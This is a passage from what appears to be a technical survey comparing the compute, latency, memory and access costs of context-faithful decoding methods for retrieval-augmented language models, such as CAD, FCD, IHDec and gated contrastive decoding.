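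Khandelwal and colleagues shortened the wait by running the two streams in parallel on two V100 GPUs. On 500 NQ-Swap questions with Llama 3 8B, CAD took 1.23 seconds on average, AdaCAD 1.24 and CoCoA 1.63. The paper gives these as times per token, but they are more likely times per answer, because a second or more per token would be about 20 times slower than Yu and colleagues measured. It gives no time for ordinary decoding, so we can't tell how much of CAD's extra wait the second GPU removed. This setup also uses two GPUs for each answer, and each GPU needs its own copy of the weights.

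CoCoA's extra 0.4 seconds is surprising because its signals come from the two distributions CAD has already computed. The calculations are about as simple as AdaCAD's divergence, which added only 0.01 seconds. The implementation may have been inefficient, or CoCoA may have written longer answers.

Lee, Park and Lim found that FCD used 3.1 times as many tokens as sampling and took 3.1 times as long, in a test with Qwen3 8B on 200 NQ-Swap questions and one RTX A6000. Running the three streams as one batch can save time when a GPU has spare capacity, but here generation time rose as much as the token count. The answers were short, so most of the work was probably reading three long prompts, which already keeps a GPU busy.

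### Sharing work between streams

Two streams can share the cache for any text that begins both prompts, because no token attends to later ones. Lee, Park and Lim put the instruction before the passage, so changing the instruction changes the cached vectors of every passage token, and the model has to process the whole passage again. If the instruction came after the passage, both streams could share the passage's cache, and contrasting the instruction would process about as few extra tokens as CAD. The new order could also change how well the model follows the instruction, so it would need its own test.

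*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shares more than the opening of the prompt between its predictions. It is designed to make a model obey an operator's instructions over a user's when the two conflict. At each token, it computes three or five versions of the prediction, most of them with part of the conversation hidden. The versions use the same sequence of tokens and run as one batch with a shared cache. On models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues report roughly twice the latency of ordinary decoding, so these predictions take about as long as CAD's two. They also report very little extra memory, but this grows with the square of the conversation's length and may not stay small for very long documents.

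Sharing one cache in this way would cause a problem in RAG. The question usually comes after the passage, so the question's cached vectors already contain information from the passage. Hiding the passage from only the newest token would leave that information in place, so the result would not be the model's true prior distribution. Putting the question first could avoid this.

### Paying in advance or at every token

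Removing or strengthening fixed parts of a model adds almost no computation per answer, but it requires finding those parts first. To find memory heads, PH3 runs the model once for every head and example. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so 200 examples take about 205,000 forward passes, and a search for context heads takes about the same number. After that, generation takes one pass per token, as in ordinary decoding. ParamMute can even save computation during generation by skipping the feed-forward layers it switches off.

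Suppose the search prompts have 30 tokens each and the system later writes 500-token answers. CAD's extra computation then matches that of the search after about 11,000 answers if measured in tokens, or about 410 if measured in forward passes. The figures differ because each search pass reads a whole prompt, while most passes of CAD's contrast stream read a single token. Both figures are small for a busy service but large for someone running a few hundred questions. A new model needs a new search, although a fine-tuned version of the same model might not, since heads mostly keep their roles under further training.

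Before generation, JuICE runs a search that takes about 25,000 passes in a model of the same size, using four examples in three forms and scaling each head up and down. It then needs two passes for every generated token.

Choosing the strength for contrastive decoding also takes compute before the method is used. Lee, Park and Lim tried 18 pairs of strengths for FCD on 1,000 development questions with each of six models, which required 108,000 answers with three streams each. All the experiments in their paper, including these, took about 310 GPU hours. Using one pair of strengths for every model avoids a separate search for each, but CAD's losses on OLMo 2 and Yi show that a strength chosen on some models can fail on others.

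### Gradients, attention weights and extra calls

A backward pass takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes. It also needs the intermediate results of every layer for every token, which ordinary generation discards. These results use far more memory than the key and value vectors in the cache.

Gradient methods are therefore poorly suited to correcting every token. Finding which words of the passage affect the next token requires a backward pass through the whole passage, and the usual cache doesn't hold the intermediate results this needs. Unless the program stores them separately, it must process the prompt and the answer so far again at each step. For a 500-token answer in the example above, it would process about 1.15 million tokens in forward passes alone, 450 times as many as ordinary decoding. MIRAGE avoids this by waiting until the answer is complete and running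 backward passes only for the few tokens that the passage changed most.

IRCAN computes its gradients before generation. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, so measuring every neuron separately by replacing its value would take about 459,000 forward passes per example. Moving all of a layer's neurons together along the path from baseline to end point instead takes 640 forward and backward passes, with 20 points per layer. This makes the scores approximate, because each gradient also reflects changes in the layer's other neurons.

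Reading attention weights adds less overhead, but only if the program reads few of them. The fastest attention software usually doesn't output the weights, so a method that needs them may have to use slower code. For the 2,050-token prompt, each of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads computes a grid of up to 2,050 by 2,050 weights, and saving all the grids in full would take about 8.6 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. DAGCD needs only the newest token's weights over the passage in ten heads, about 20,000 numbers per step. Its classifier also needs labelled examples in advance.

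CoRect requires several of these kinds of extra computation. It runs two streams, reads the last layer's attention, and can choose which feed-forward layers to correct only after it has computed the prediction. The later layers then have to run again for the correction to affect the token, so CoRect probably needs closer to three passes per token than two.

Fact-level methods add calls to the model, and FaithfulRAG makes three before the one that answers. Suppose those three calls output 50, 130 and 100 tokens, and the final call writes 150 tokens of reasoning before a 10-token answer. The model then generates 440 tokens instead of 10. At the speeds assumed earlier, this takes over 13 seconds, compared with 0.7 for ordinary decoding and 1.0 for CAD. The calls can't run in parallel because each one uses the previous one's output. The total number of tokens processed would still be less than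 double that of ordinary decoding, since the first three prompts don't contain the passage.

### Skipping the second pass

Many tokens need no correction, so a program could run the contrast stream only when the model is unsure. If θ is the share of tokens that trigger it, the average cost is

1 + θ passes per generated token

*CHASD* (Huang, Zhang and Luo, 2026) applies this idea to models that describe images. It first makes an ordinary prediction and keeps it if the most probable token has a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise, it adds noise to the parts of the image that receive the most attention and subtracts the prediction for the altered image from the original one. It usually skips this extra step for words such as "of" and uses it for uncertain names of objects.

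In the example with a 500-token answer, setting θ = 0.2 would reduce CAD from 1,000 passes to 600 and the waiting time from 30.4 seconds to about 18.4. It would save few tokens, because the contrast stream still has to process every answer token it skipped before its next prediction. But it can process them together in one pass, which takes less time than processing them one at a time. CHASD can't save work this way because it alters the image differently each time and has to process the altered image and the text again.

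If only the tokens of the final answer needed correction, θ could be very low. It would be about 0.05 in the NQ-Swap outputs that Yu and colleagues sorted, where 268 of 5,712 generated tokens belonged to the answer. A real gate can't identify these tokens in advance. In short replies, it can also skip a smaller share of the tokens, since most of them are part of the answer.

The gate can also skip tokens that need correction. In the Argentina example, the model gives "two" a probability of 73% with the passage, so a threshold of 0.5 would leave the memorised answer in place. A threshold of 0.8 would trigger the contrast there but not in the agreement case, where the correct answer A has a probability of 85%. A higher threshold means a larger θ, and the gate still skips any memorised answer with a probability above the threshold.

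Most methods that adapt to conflict can't use such a gate without changing their rule. AdaCAD, CoCoA, FIDES and ARR need the prior distribution to calculate their signals, so they must run the second pass before they can determine whether it matters. No-Worse CAD used as many tokens as CAD, even though it hardly ever uses its contrastive decoder. COIECD is an exception because, at its published strength, it needs the prior distribution only for conflicting tokens. A program could therefore skip the second pass for the other tokens and produce the same answer.

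Other gates act on whole answers instead of single tokens. Zhou and colleagues' classifier can skip the contrast stream for an answer, and Accept-or-Repair skips it whenever the passage supports the first answer. Skipping the stream entirely also saves the memory its cache would use. A token-level gate has to keep that cache in case a later token triggers the contrast.

### What the methods need access to

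Many developers use a model through a company's interface and can't run these methods. Contrastive decoding needs the probabilities or logits of the whole vocabulary under both prompts, and it has to control the choice of each token. Khandelwal and colleagues noted in 2025 that closed interfaces typically return only the generated text. Some return log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but this varies by provider and changes over time, so developers have to check the current documentation.

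A short list of log-probabilities is a weak substitute. When the prompt contains only the question, the passage's answer may be missing from the list because the model's memory makes it unlikely. The program would also have to request one token at a time and resend the prompt each time. For a 500-token answer, CAD would then take 1,000 requests and send about 1.3 million tokens, unless the provider stores repeated prompts.

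Methods that change attention heads, neurons or layers need the model's weights and control over the software that runs it, not just output probabilities. In practice, this means using an open-weight model on the developer's own or rented hardware. IHDec has the same restriction because it has to mask parts of the prompt inside the network.

A developer who receives only text from the model can still use a stricter prompt, which takes 1.03 times the tokens, or FaithfulRAG, which needs only ordinary model calls and a separate embedding model. One version of Accept-or-Repair also takes its repairs from the strict prompt instead of contrastive decoding. It used 1.56 times the tokens of sampling, a little less than the full method, and its string check runs outside the model. On multiple-choice questions, however, the memory veto would work only if the interface let the developer exclude tokens.
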